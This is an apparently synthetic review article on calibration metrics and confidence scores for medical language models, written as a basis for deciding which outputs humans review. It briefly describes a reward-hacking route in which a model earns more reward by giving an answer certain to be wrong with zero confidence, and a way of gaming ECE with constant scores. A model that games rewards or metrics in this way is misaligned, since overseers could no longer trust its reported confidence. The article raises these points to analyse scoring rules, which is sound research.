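# Confidence and reliability metrics for language model outputs as a basis for human oversight in healthcare

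## Confidence scores and human oversight of medical language models

A large language model learns statistical patterns from large collections of text and writes new text in response to a request. Hospitals and medical researchers use these models to find diseases in clinical notes, assign standard codes to records and suggest diagnoses. The models make mistakes, and a wrong output usually reads as fluently as a right one. No hospital that runs a model over hundreds of thousands of documents has the staff to check every output with equal care, so someone has to decide which outputs to accept and which to review.

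The usual proposal is to guide human oversight with a confidence score, a number indicating how likely an output is to be correct. A model can generate this number when prompted, or software can compute it from the model's internal probabilities or from the agreement among repeated runs. Whether the score is suitable for guiding oversight depends first on what "correct" means.

### Two kinds of task

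Biomedical natural language processing (NLP) uses computers to process clinical or scientific text. In this field, "disease identification" can refer to two quite different tasks.

Suppose a radiologist writes, "Small left pleural effusion. No evidence of pneumonia." A model that extracts disease mentions should list pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) as present and pneumonia as mentioned but ruled out. A person can check the output in seconds using only these two sentences. Typical errors are overlooking the "no", missing a mention, or adding a disease that the report doesn't mention.

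A model might receive a whole case, such as an older patient with fever, a cough and a raised white-cell count, and propose pneumonia as the diagnosis. Whether that is correct depends on the patient's actual condition, which the record may not contain enough information to reveal. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* cites a survey of 32 primary care clinics in which 13.6% of consultations had missing clinical information. The reference answer can also be open to dispute. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared ten frontier models on hospital inpatients and used a jury of three language models to grade the diagnoses. All three jurors ranked GPT-5.1 highest and the diagnoses made on the ward lowest. Because correctness was judged by other models, a confidence score tested against those grades would inherit any errors the jury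 made.

### Accuracy, reliability, trustworthiness and trust

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right. Reliability also requires the model to give the same right answer on repeated tries. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on everyday questions that most people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when credit required right answers across repeated tries and close variants of a question. These were not medical questions, but there is no obvious reason to expect the gap to disappear in hospital use.

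The usual tests may not detect when a model's orders vary between identical runs. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, gave small open models simulated clinical tasks that can require ordering tests or drugs, and ran each task five times with identical inputs. In the more random setting, Llama-3.1-8B placed orders in 43 tasks, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 22 of those tasks, the benchmark failed all five runs, so its pass-or-fail score did not reflect the variation.

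A model can also be consistent and wrong. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested Gemma 2, a small open model, on 200 medical exam questions, each phrased five ways. On 77 of them, the model chose the same wrong option every time. In older tests of GPT-4-era models, *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) likewise found no correlation between consistency and diagnostic accuracy.

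People trust a system when they rely on it, and the system is trustworthy when it deserves that reliance. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, which reports the views of an expert panel, describes trust as giving an AI system discretionary power over a particular task and argues for promoting only warranted trust. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical decision support, distinguishes over-trust, which leads clinicians to accept bad advice, from under-trust, which leads them to dismiss good advice.

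Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, define trusting an algorithm as relying on it while relaxing the checks that make it reliable. In their view, this kind of trust belongs with the people and institutions that can answer for a system, such as its developer, the regulator and the hospital that monitors it, while an individual output warrants only as much reliance as someone has validated.

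A confidence score is therefore a partial proxy for trustworthiness. It reflects how likely an error is, but not how much harm the error would do. It applies only to what the model produced, so a disease that the model failed to extract may have no score. It is also meaningful only across many cases. Hanhart and Zohar point out that a model can return 0.94 while being systematically miscalibrated for a group of patients or a type of imaging device outside its training. They conclude that clinicians should read the score as information about the model, never as reassurance about the patient.

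Like laboratory tests, confidence scores are validated on populations and then used to inform decisions about individuals. They can still be useful, but someone has to know whether the patient resembles those on whom the score was tested. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI* argues more broadly that technical conditions alone cannot define trustworthiness.

### Measuring a confidence score

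Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of outputs that are right. Of all outputs scored 80%, about 80% should be correct. The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an evaluator sorts outputs into groups with similar scores, finds the gap between average score and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

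$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of outputs, $M$ is the number of groups, and $n_m$ is the number of outputs in group $m$; $\mathrm{acc}_m$ is the share of outputs in that group that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ is their average confidence score. A value of zero is best. The result depends partly on how the evaluator draws the groups. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) complain in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that researchers rarely justify this choice.

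The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between each score $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Neither formula isolates discrimination, which is how well the scores rank right outputs above wrong ones. For that, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

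$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(s^{+}>s^{-})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s^{+}=s^{-})$$

The symbols $s^{+}$ and $s^{-}$ are the scores of the right and the wrong output. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Adding the same amount to every score leaves AUROC unchanged because the order stays the same.

One language model can be more accurate than another but less well calibrated. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked each of six models 2,000 multiple-choice medical questions and had it rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 came second in accuracy, at 90.4%, but fifth in calibration, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly less accurate, at 88.6%, but had the lowest ECE, 0.060.

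### Two worked examples

Take 100 clinical notes from which a model extracts a disease. It gives 50 of its outputs a score of 0.9, and 40 of those are right. It gives the other 50 a score of 0.6, and 35 of those are right. In the high-scoring group accuracy is 0.80 against a score of 0.90; in the low-scoring group it is 0.70 against 0.60. Both gaps are 0.10, and so

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\tfrac{50}{100}\times 0.10+\tfrac{50}{100}\times 0.10=0.10$$

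The model is overconfident at a score of 0.9 and underconfident at 0.6. Here the two gaps cancel out, so the average score equals the overall accuracy of 0.75, and comparing only the averages would reveal neither gap.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the size of the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, but not whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. Boie and colleagues are therefore wrong to read an ECE of 0.10 as implying at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten decisions. *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes* provides a counterexample, a model with an average confidence of 0.84 and an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and spurious extractions) of 0.986. Its calibration error grew during training because its answers improved while its confidence stayed the same.

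A second model might also be right on 75 of 100 notes but give every output a score of 0.75. All outputs then fall into one group, where the gap between score and accuracy is zero, so the ECE is zero too. Every comparison between a right and a wrong output is a tie, which makes the AUROC 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a reviewer who has time to read only half the notes choose which half to read. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a developer can push ECE toward zero by assigning every output a score equal to the model's overall accuracy.

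The first model ranks outputs slightly better. Its 75 right and 25 wrong outputs form 1,875 pairs. The right output has the higher score in 600 pairs and ties in 925. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (600 + 462.5) / 1,875, or about 0.57. The table also includes a third case, in which someone changes the first model's scores to match the observed accuracy, so that 0.9 becomes 0.8 and 0.6 becomes 0.7.

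| | Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 | Same model, relabelled 0.8 and 0.7 | Always 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.195 | 0.185 | 0.1875 |
| AUROC | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Errors found by reviewing the 50 lowest-scored notes | 15 of 25 | 15 of 25 | 12.5 of 25 on average |

The constant model beats the original two-score model on both ECE and the Brier score, although only the two-score model helps a reviewer. A decomposition of the Brier score, which *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) applies to medical image models, explains the Brier result. The score equals a calibration term, minus a term for how much the groups differ in accuracy, plus a constant that depends only on overall accuracy. For the two-score model that is 0.0100 − 0.0025 + 0.1875, so its poor calibration worsens the score by more than its weak discrimination improves it.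 Relabelling removes the calibration term without changing the ranking. Miscalibration can therefore often be repaired, at least where labelled examples exist, but no relabelling that keeps the order of the scores can improve how well they rank.

### Confidence in an answer is not the probability of disease

A model's confidence that its answer is correct is different from the probability that a patient has a disease. Tang and Chen make this distinction and evaluate the model's confidence in its chosen answer. If a radiologist writes that a shadow "may represent early pneumonia", an extraction model can be 99% confident that the report mentions pneumonia, and be right, while the patient's chance of having pneumonia is one in five. In diagnosis, the two numbers are more closely related and easier to confuse. If a model puts the chance of a blood clot in the lung at 5% and answers "no clot",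 its confidence in that answer is 95%. A clinician may still order a scan, because a 5% chance of missing a clot can be too high.

Clinicians also need the probability of disease. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that a 20% chance of pneumonia has very different implications from a 90% chance. They tested whether two older models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B, could estimate the probability of sepsis, arrhythmia and heart failure from the records of 660 hospital patients. One method converted the models' token probabilities for "yes" and "no" into a disease probability. The results always fell between 0.323 and 0.337, and the AUROC, which here measures how well the estimates rank patients with the disease above those without it, averaged 0.499. Yet the ECE for sepsis was only 0.07, slightly lower than the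 0.09 of a conventional classifier that ranked patients better. The method's behavior on real patient data was almost the same as that of the constant model in the worked example.

Clinicians are not good at these estimates either. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (2023) compared GPT-4 with 553 clinicians. In one pneumonia case, the reference probability before testing was 25% to 42%, but the median estimate was 72% from the model and 80% from the clinicians. Half of the model's estimates over 100 runs were between 69% and 78%, so they were consistent but far too high.

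### Forms of oversight

The most cautious arrangement is for a person to check every output against the record before anyone uses it. This requires no confidence score, but it saves little labour. It also assumes that reviewers stay alert through long runs of correct outputs, which is doubtful because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it.

Reviewing only flagged outputs is where confidence scores come in. People read whatever falls below a threshold and accept the rest. A higher threshold catches more errors and sends more correct outputs to review along with them. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, simulated the savings on records of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. GPT-5-mini had to decide at each change of drugs whether a new line of treatment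 had begun. The goal was to leave no more than 5% of patients with an uncorrected error:

| How reviewers chose patients | Share of patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| Lowest confidence stated by the model | 62.2% |
| Lowest confidence based on clinicians' earlier decisions in similar cases | 44.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |

Even the model's own stated confidence saved a good deal of reading in this simulation. But the simulation covers only one disease and one model, and under any of these rules, the remaining errors are among the patients nobody reviewed.

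Reviewers can estimate how many accepted outputs contain errors by auditing a random sample of them, whatever their confidence scores. If they find 10 errors in 200 outputs, the true error rate is probably between 2% and 8%. Auditing doesn't correct errors outside the sample, and a small audit can easily miss a problem confined to a rare disease or a small group of patients.

Monitoring outcomes means tracking whether later tests confirm the diagnoses, how often clinicians overrule the system, and whether patients come to harm. It can reveal failures that reviewers could not find by reading the output, but the evidence arrives late, and an outcome can have many possible causes. Hospitals can combine all four forms of oversight, and the disagreement is over which they should rely on most.

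There are five competing views on what human oversight of medical language models should rely on. *A Study of Calibration as a Measurement of Trustworthiness* represents the first, which treats calibration as a measure of whether a model should be relied on. Supporters of the second mainly want to use scores to direct reviewers to the answers most likely to be wrong. A third group wants statistical guarantees, with thresholds that keep the error rate below a stated limit under stated assumptions. A fourth prefers to give clinicians evidence they can check themselves, and a fifth favors oversight of the whole system, including the staff, monitoring and accountability around the model. These groups disagree about whether scores separate right answers from wrong ones, whether they still do so when conditions change, and whether clinicians act well on them.

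## How a confidence score is obtained from a language model

In an invented example, a 58-year-old woman has sudden breathlessness and sharp chest pain two days after a long flight. A hospital asks a language model for the most likely diagnosis, and the model answers "pulmonary embolism", a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. Staff then run the same request five more times with some randomness switched on. The model answers "pulmonary embolism" twice, and "blood clot in the lung", "pneumonia" and "pericarditis" (inflammation of the sac around the heart) once each.

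The standard methods give confidence scores from 0.26 to 0.90 for this one diagnosis. The inputs below are made up, but researchers use these formulas.

### Token probability

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. For an answer of $N$ tokens $s_1,\dots,s_N$ to a request $x$:

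$$P(s\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)$$

Suppose "pulmonary embolism" has three tokens with probabilities of 0.60, 0.90 and (after rounding) 1.00. The product is 0.54. Long disease names tend to get low products because they multiply more numbers below 1, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead:

$$g=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)\right)^{1/N}$$

That gives 0.81. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this kind of length correction has had some success in practice but has little theory behind it. One reason for caution is that easily predicted tokens pull the average up. In this example, nearly all the doubt is in the first token, where the model could have started naming a different disease. After "pulmonary", the rest of the name is easy to predict.

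Token probabilities can also be misleading when they are measured after a model has settled on an answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) averaged them over the final answers of a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers. The scores ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.72, but were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.36. The model had usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, so the probability of the final answer was high whether or not it was right.

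This method adds almost no computation, since one run produces both the answer and the score. But it requires token probabilities, which companies don't always provide. They were unavailable for GPT-4 when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but available by the time the paper came out. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial services still frequently withhold them. Access can change between versions of one product, so a hospital has to check the exact version it plans to use. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can read the probabilities directly.

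### Scoring a fixed list of answers

Sometimes the possible answers are known in advance, as with a set of billing codes or a yes-or-no question about one disease. Software can then compute the probability of each candidate $c_k$ and divide it by the total:

$$p_k=\frac{P(c_k\mid x)}{\sum_j P(c_j\mid x)}$$

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.54 to "pulmonary embolism", 0.16 to "pneumonia" and 0.08 to "pericarditis", dividing each by their total of 0.78 gives shares of 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. The obvious confidence score is the largest share, 0.69.

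*Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, a study of epilepsy, summarizes the list differently. It takes a model's likelihood estimates for the brain regions where a patient's seizures might start and computes their entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. With $K$ candidates, the score is

$$C=1-\frac{H}{\ln K},\qquad H=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k$$

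For the invented patient, this comes to 0.26. The same three probabilities give either 0.69 or 0.26, depending on the method, and only 0.69 is meant as a chance of being right. In the epilepsy study, changing only the prompting method raised the average score by up to 35%.

Scoring a list of candidate diagnoses takes one calculation per candidate and requires token probabilities. The list must also include the correct diagnosis. If the patient has a tear in the aorta and the list omits it, the shares of the three listed diagnoses still add up to 1, so the scores don't show that the correct diagnosis is missing.

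### Verbalized confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how certain it is. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) does this with two requests. The first asks the model a clinical question. The second shows the model the question and its answer, and asks for a certainty score. For example, the model might return a score of 90% for a diagnosis of embolism.

A user can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, through any chat window and at little extra cost. The model generates "90" as it generates any other text, so the number need not match its token probabilities or how often it gives the same answer when asked again. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to rate its confidence in its answers to trivia questions from 0 to 10. It mostly chose 8 or higher, and 63% of its answers were correct.

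### Sampling agreement

Software can also run the request $n$ times and count how often the most common answer appears. If $n_k$ runs give answer $k$, the score is

$$c=\max_k\frac{n_k}{n}$$

If three of five runs of the model give a clot in the lung as the diagnosis, the confidence score is 0.60. If one of the three is worded "blood clot in the lung", a program that only matches exact wording would not count it as the same diagnosis as the other two and would report 0.40. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but five runs take about five times as much computation as one.

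Wang and colleagues point out that this score is too high on average, because the same runs are used to choose the answer and to measure its frequency. If a model is evenly split between two diagnoses, one of them must still win at least three of five runs, and the winner's share averages 0.69 instead of 0.50. To correct this, they pick the answer with one set of runs and measure its frequency in another. If two of five further runs named the embolism, the patient's score would be 0.40. This score is slightly too low on average, because the first set sometimes picks an answer that isn't the model's most frequent one. Both errors disappear as the number of runs grows.

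Sampling agreement estimates how often the model would give the same answer again, and only testing can show whether that predicts correctness. More runs don't help when the model is consistently wrong, as Gemma 2 was on 77 of its exam questions.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues built semantic entropy to deal with different wordings of the same answer. The software samples several answers (they used ten for short questions), groups them by meaning, and measures how widely the answers spread over the groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. If $P(C_i\mid x)$ is the probability of group $C_i$, then

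$$SE=-\sum_i P(C_i\mid x)\ln P(C_i\mid x)$$

The full method estimates the group probabilities from token probabilities. A simpler version uses the share of samples in each group, needs only the generated text, and performed about as well. For the invented patient, the shares are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, so the semantic entropy is 0.95. Without grouping it would be 1.33. Zero means that every sample has the same meaning, and five different diagnoses would give the maximum of 1.61. A higher value therefore means less confidence. Dividing the entropy by its maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 0.41, which is still not a probability but, like the other scores, rises with confidence.

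Across 30 combinations of tasks and older open models, including Llama 2, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. Most of the questions were not medical, though one dataset covered the life sciences.

Grouping can go wrong. In one of their examples, the judge put an answer with a full date in a different group from one with only the year, which made the model look uncertain. Medicine has many similar cases. "Bacterial pneumonia" implies "pneumonia" but not the reverse, so a rule that requires each answer to imply the other separates them even when the distinction doesn't matter for the task. Multiple-choice questions don't need a judge, and Testoni and Calixto group the samples by the option chosen.

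Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for errors that vary arbitrarily from run to run. They say it doesn't address errors a model makes consistently.

### Hybrids

Some methods combine these approaches. P(True) prompts the model with its main answer and several sampled alternatives, has it judge whether the main answer is true, and uses the token probability of "true" as the score. Suppose the score is 0.78 in this example.

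Another hybrid weights each run's vote by its stated confidence. If the three embolism runs state 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, and the other two state 0.60 and 0.40, embolism gets 2.55 of a total weight of 3.55, or 0.72. Damani and colleagues used such weights to choose between answers and got higher accuracy than with a plain majority vote. SteerConf asks for confidence under instructions with different levels of caution and merges the replies. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on medical images.

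| Method | Score for the embolism | Model runs | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | 0.54 | 1 | Token probabilities |
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.81 | 1 | Token probabilities |
| Top share of a fixed list | 0.69 | 1 per candidate | Token probabilities |
| Entropy score over the same list | 0.26 | 1 per candidate | Token probabilities |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.90 | 1 or 2 | Text only |
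| Sampling agreement, grouped by meaning | 0.60 | 5 | Text only |
| Semantic entropy, rescaled | 0.41 | 5, plus comparisons of meaning | Text only |
| P(True) | 0.78 | Several samples, plus 1 judgment | Token probabilities |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 0.72 | 5 | Text only |

If a hospital had a person review every diagnosis scored below 0.75, this one would skip review under three of these methods and be reviewed under the other six. A threshold chosen for one method therefore can't be assumed to work for another. Finding out which score is right would also take many cases with known answers, rather than a single patient.

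### Recalibration

Recalibration uses cases with known answers to adjust a model's confidence scores after training. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues made the need for it widely known in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They found that newer image classifiers were more accurate than older ones but badly overconfident. Their explanation was that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still improve its training score by raising the probabilities it assigns to its answers.

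The remedy they recommended was temperature scaling. A model computes a raw number, or logit, $z_k$ for each candidate before converting these numbers into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one constant $T$, chosen to fit the labelled examples:

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T)}$$

A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even. With $T=2$, the patient's 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10 become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The embolism still has the highest probability, so the model's answer and accuracy don't change. Platt scaling, an older, related method, fits two constants and also works on a single score.

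Histogram binning groups labelled examples with similar scores and replaces each score with the share of that group that was right. The relabelling of 0.9 to 0.8 in the earlier worked example was histogram binning with two groups. Isotonic regression chooses the groups and their new values together, with the condition that a higher original score never gets a lower new one. Suppose a hospital has 150 labelled outputs:

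| Stated confidence | Right outputs | After histogram binning | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32 of 50 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 28 of 50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 40 of 50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Histogram binning and isotonic regression both change the stated confidence of 0.90 for the invented patient to 0.80. They differ at lower scores, because outputs scored 0.80 were right less often than outputs scored 0.70. Histogram binning reverses the order of these two scores, while isotonic regression gives them the same value.

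A strictly increasing adjustment can do neither. Higher scores stay higher and ties stay ties, so the AUROC can't change.

Temperature scaling is a strictly increasing function of a yes-or-no score, so it doesn't change how cases rank by that score. With three or more candidate answers, it preserves the ranking of candidates within each case but can change the ranking of cases by top score. Suppose one case has probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another has 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01. The first case has the higher top score, but with $T=2$ the top scores become 0.46 and 0.51, and the order reverses.

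Applying binning or isotonic regression to every candidate answer's probability can change which answer ranks highest. *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) notes that these methods don't preserve accuracy, but that a strictly increasing version of isotonic regression does.

Recalibration often works well on verbalized confidence, but it can make other scores less calibrated. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that after isotonic regression, stated scores were competitive in expected calibration error (ECE) with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal activity. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) recalibrated scores from Qwen2.5-7B on texts about US monetary policy. Platt scaling cut the ECE of verbalized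 confidence from 0.355 to 0.044. However, it raised the ECE of the geometric mean of token probabilities, which was already fairly well calibrated, from 0.063 to 0.119.

Recalibration removed the overconfidence from the verbalized scores, but the recalibrated scores were of little help in choosing which outputs to check. Their Brier score was 0.250, the same as a constant score of 0.5 would get.

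The fitting can also fail. In a test of gender bias, *The Confidence Trap* (2026) found that temperature scaling pushed all scores toward 0.5 and Platt scaling pushed them toward 0 and 1, while isotonic regression worked. Anyone who recalibrates should therefore check the result on labelled cases not used in the fitting. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) does this by fitting on half of its held-out medical questions and measuring ECE on the other half. Guo and colleagues also assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones, which a hospital can't take for granted.

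### Training a model to state its confidence

Developers can train a model to produce better confidence scores instead of correcting them afterwards. Two papers from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. Both base the reward on a proper scoring rule, a formula whose average result is best when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right.

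Bani-Harouni and colleagues use a logarithmic rule. For stated confidence $q$, the reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}\ln q & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \ln(1-q) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a model is right on 60% of cases like the invented patient's. A stated confidence of 0.9 on every case gives an average score of −0.98, because the wrong answers are penalized heavily. A stated confidence of 0.6 gives −0.67, the highest average possible with a single value.

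Training Llama-3-8B this way on trivia questions lowered its ECE from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while its accuracy stayed at 63%. The improvement partly carried over to medical exam questions without medical training. On those questions, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. ECE did not improve on commonsense questions. The experiments covered only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

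Damani and colleagues train the answer and the confidence together. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives 1 point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. They subtract a Brier penalty, where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model outputs a confidence of exactly $p$, the average reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. The average reward is highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right and outputs that chance as its confidence.

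The logarithmic rule could favor wrong answers here, because its penalty has no upper limit. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence would earn 0.60 for accuracy minus an average penalty of 0.67, or −0.07. It would earn more, exactly 0, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. With the Brier penalty, the first strategy earns 0.36 and the second still earns 0. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the answer first and rewarding only the confidence.

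On questions that required combining several paragraphs, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained with the Brier reward had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62% and 63%. Prompting the ordinary model to analyze its uncertainty only lowered its ECE to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward. On six other sets of questions, the model trained with the Brier reward had an ECE of 0.21, which was much better than 0.46 after ordinary training but still high. Its confidence scores for contradictory answers to those questions also tended to add up to more than 1.

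Senoglu and colleagues trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model, with a Brier-style loss on questions about medical images. They sampled ten responses to each question and used the share that were correct as the target for the stated confidence. They also replaced some images with black ones to train the model to lower its confidence when the image contained no information. On new questions from the same dataset, the trained model had an AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.693 for SteerConf. SteerConf had the better ECE, 0.050 against 0.184, because its scores clustered around the average accuracy, which is the constant-score problem from the worked examples. On a much harder dataset, where the models answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly, no method ranked answers meaningfully better than chance.

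### Models that output a distribution over decisions

Models trained with the methods above still write their confidence as text. OmniMed-Jev, Tang and Chen's medical image model, outputs probabilities without generating text. It reads an image, a question and a list of candidate answers, and a small added network scores each candidate and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Training again uses the logarithmic rule, here applied to the whole list, to reward the model for assigning probability to the annotated answer.

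Tang and Chen also trained a baseline that writes its answers as text. It started from the same 4-billion-parameter MedGemma 1.5 model and used the same 23,558 training examples and the same number of main training steps. The baseline didn't write usable confidence scores when prompted, so they used its token probabilities to score a fixed list of candidates. The test set had 726 examples.

| Task | ECE, baseline | ECE, OmniMed-Jev | Task result, baseline | Task result, OmniMed-Jev |
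|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 0.26 | 0.08 | Balanced accuracy 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Findings on chest X-rays | 0.30 | 0.01 | F1 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Counting blood cells | 0.42 | 0.04 | Average error 2.14 | 2.52 |
| Numeric measurements | 0.13 | 0.09 | Average error 3.34 | 2.95 |

Calibration improved on all four tasks, while the quality of the answers hardly changed. In classification, OmniMed-Jev got 128 of 200 images right and the baseline got 127. The baseline did better at counting, which was the only statistically clear difference in the task results.

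The calibration gap probably overstates the benefit, because the baseline's reconstructed probabilities often don't match its written answers. In classification, the reconstruction's top candidate was right 55% of the time, while the written answers were right 63.5% of the time. In counting, the reconstruction never ranked the correct count first, although the written count was exactly right in 13% of cases. For X-ray findings, the baseline had learned to write a list, but its probabilities were reconstructed from a separate yes-or-no question about each finding. The reconstruction's top choices were right 52% of the time, compared with 94% for OmniMed-Jev, even though the two models' F1 scores were similar. Tang and Chen also left the baseline's probabilities unrecalibrated, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap temperature scaling would have closed.

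The ECE of 0.01 on X-ray findings also needs context, because most findings are absent from most X-rays and "no" is usually right. Returning an empty list of findings for every X-ray would have scored an F1 of 0.52, not far below OmniMed-Jev's 0.56.

Tang and Chen acknowledge other limits. OmniMed-Jev split each X-ray's annotations into separate decisions, which gave it 155,729 training targets, while the baseline had one answer per example. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the output format from the effects of the extra supervision and the added network. All the tests used images, and the images came from the same sources as the training data, so the results don't establish that the method would work on clinical notes or at a new hospital.

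The model also depends on a complete list of candidates. When Tang and Chen removed the correct answer from the list, the model usually chose the runner-up. They also added a "none" option, which should receive more probability when the model is wrong, but the option's average probability was 0.17 on wrong decisions and 0.40 on correct ones.

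## The case for calibration as a measure of trustworthiness

When a language model's confidence scores are calibrated, hospital staff know how far to rely on an output, even if the model is often wrong. Supporters of calibration want hospitals to be able to use models this way, much as a nurse can safely use a thermometer known to read half a degree high by subtracting half a degree. Boie and colleagues take this view, writing that trustworthiness depends on calibration as well as accuracy. They warn that overconfidence can lead to unsafe recommendations, and that underconfidence can make a model less useful and weaken users' trust.

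Calibrated scores also allow calculations that a ranking alone doesn't. Suppose checking an output takes two minutes, and an error that slips through adds 40 minutes of staff work later. Checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error is above 2/40, or 5%, so staff should check everything scored below 0.95. Staff can also predict how many errors they will miss. If they accept 1,000 outputs with an average score of 0.98, about 20 should contain errors. Neither calculation works if outputs scored 0.95 are right only 70% of the time. A high AUROC would still help reviewers decide which outputs to read first, but they couldn't use the scores to decide when to stop checking.

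Poor calibration is also easy to fix by recalibration. de Oliveira, Hwang and Nanavati (2025), in *Can AI Grade Its Own Work?*, add that a record of calibration can give regulators an audit trail. They work for IQVIA, a healthcare data company, and their post promotes its software for scoring model outputs, so they have a commercial interest in the argument. However, *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, found that only a minority of studies reported calibration.

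### Partial credit and Flex-ECE

*A Study of Calibration as a Measurement of Trustworthiness* (de Oliveira, Nanavati et al., *JAMIA Open*, 2025) is the broadest test of this view in biomedical text. It evaluates nine language models on the Biomedical Language Understanding and Reasoning Benchmark (BLURB), which has 13 datasets grouped into six tasks. The tasks include finding the names of diseases, chemicals and genes, and relation extraction, which means finding stated links such as an interaction between two drugs. BLURB draws mainly on research abstracts, so the models identify diseases mentioned in published text, not in hospital notes.

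Ordinary ECE counts each output as right or wrong, which doesn't suit tasks where an answer can be partly right. The study introduced Flex-ECE (flexible expected calibration error) to deal with this. It has the same form as ECE, but each output earns credit between 0 and 1:

$$\text{Flex-ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{credit}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\right|$$

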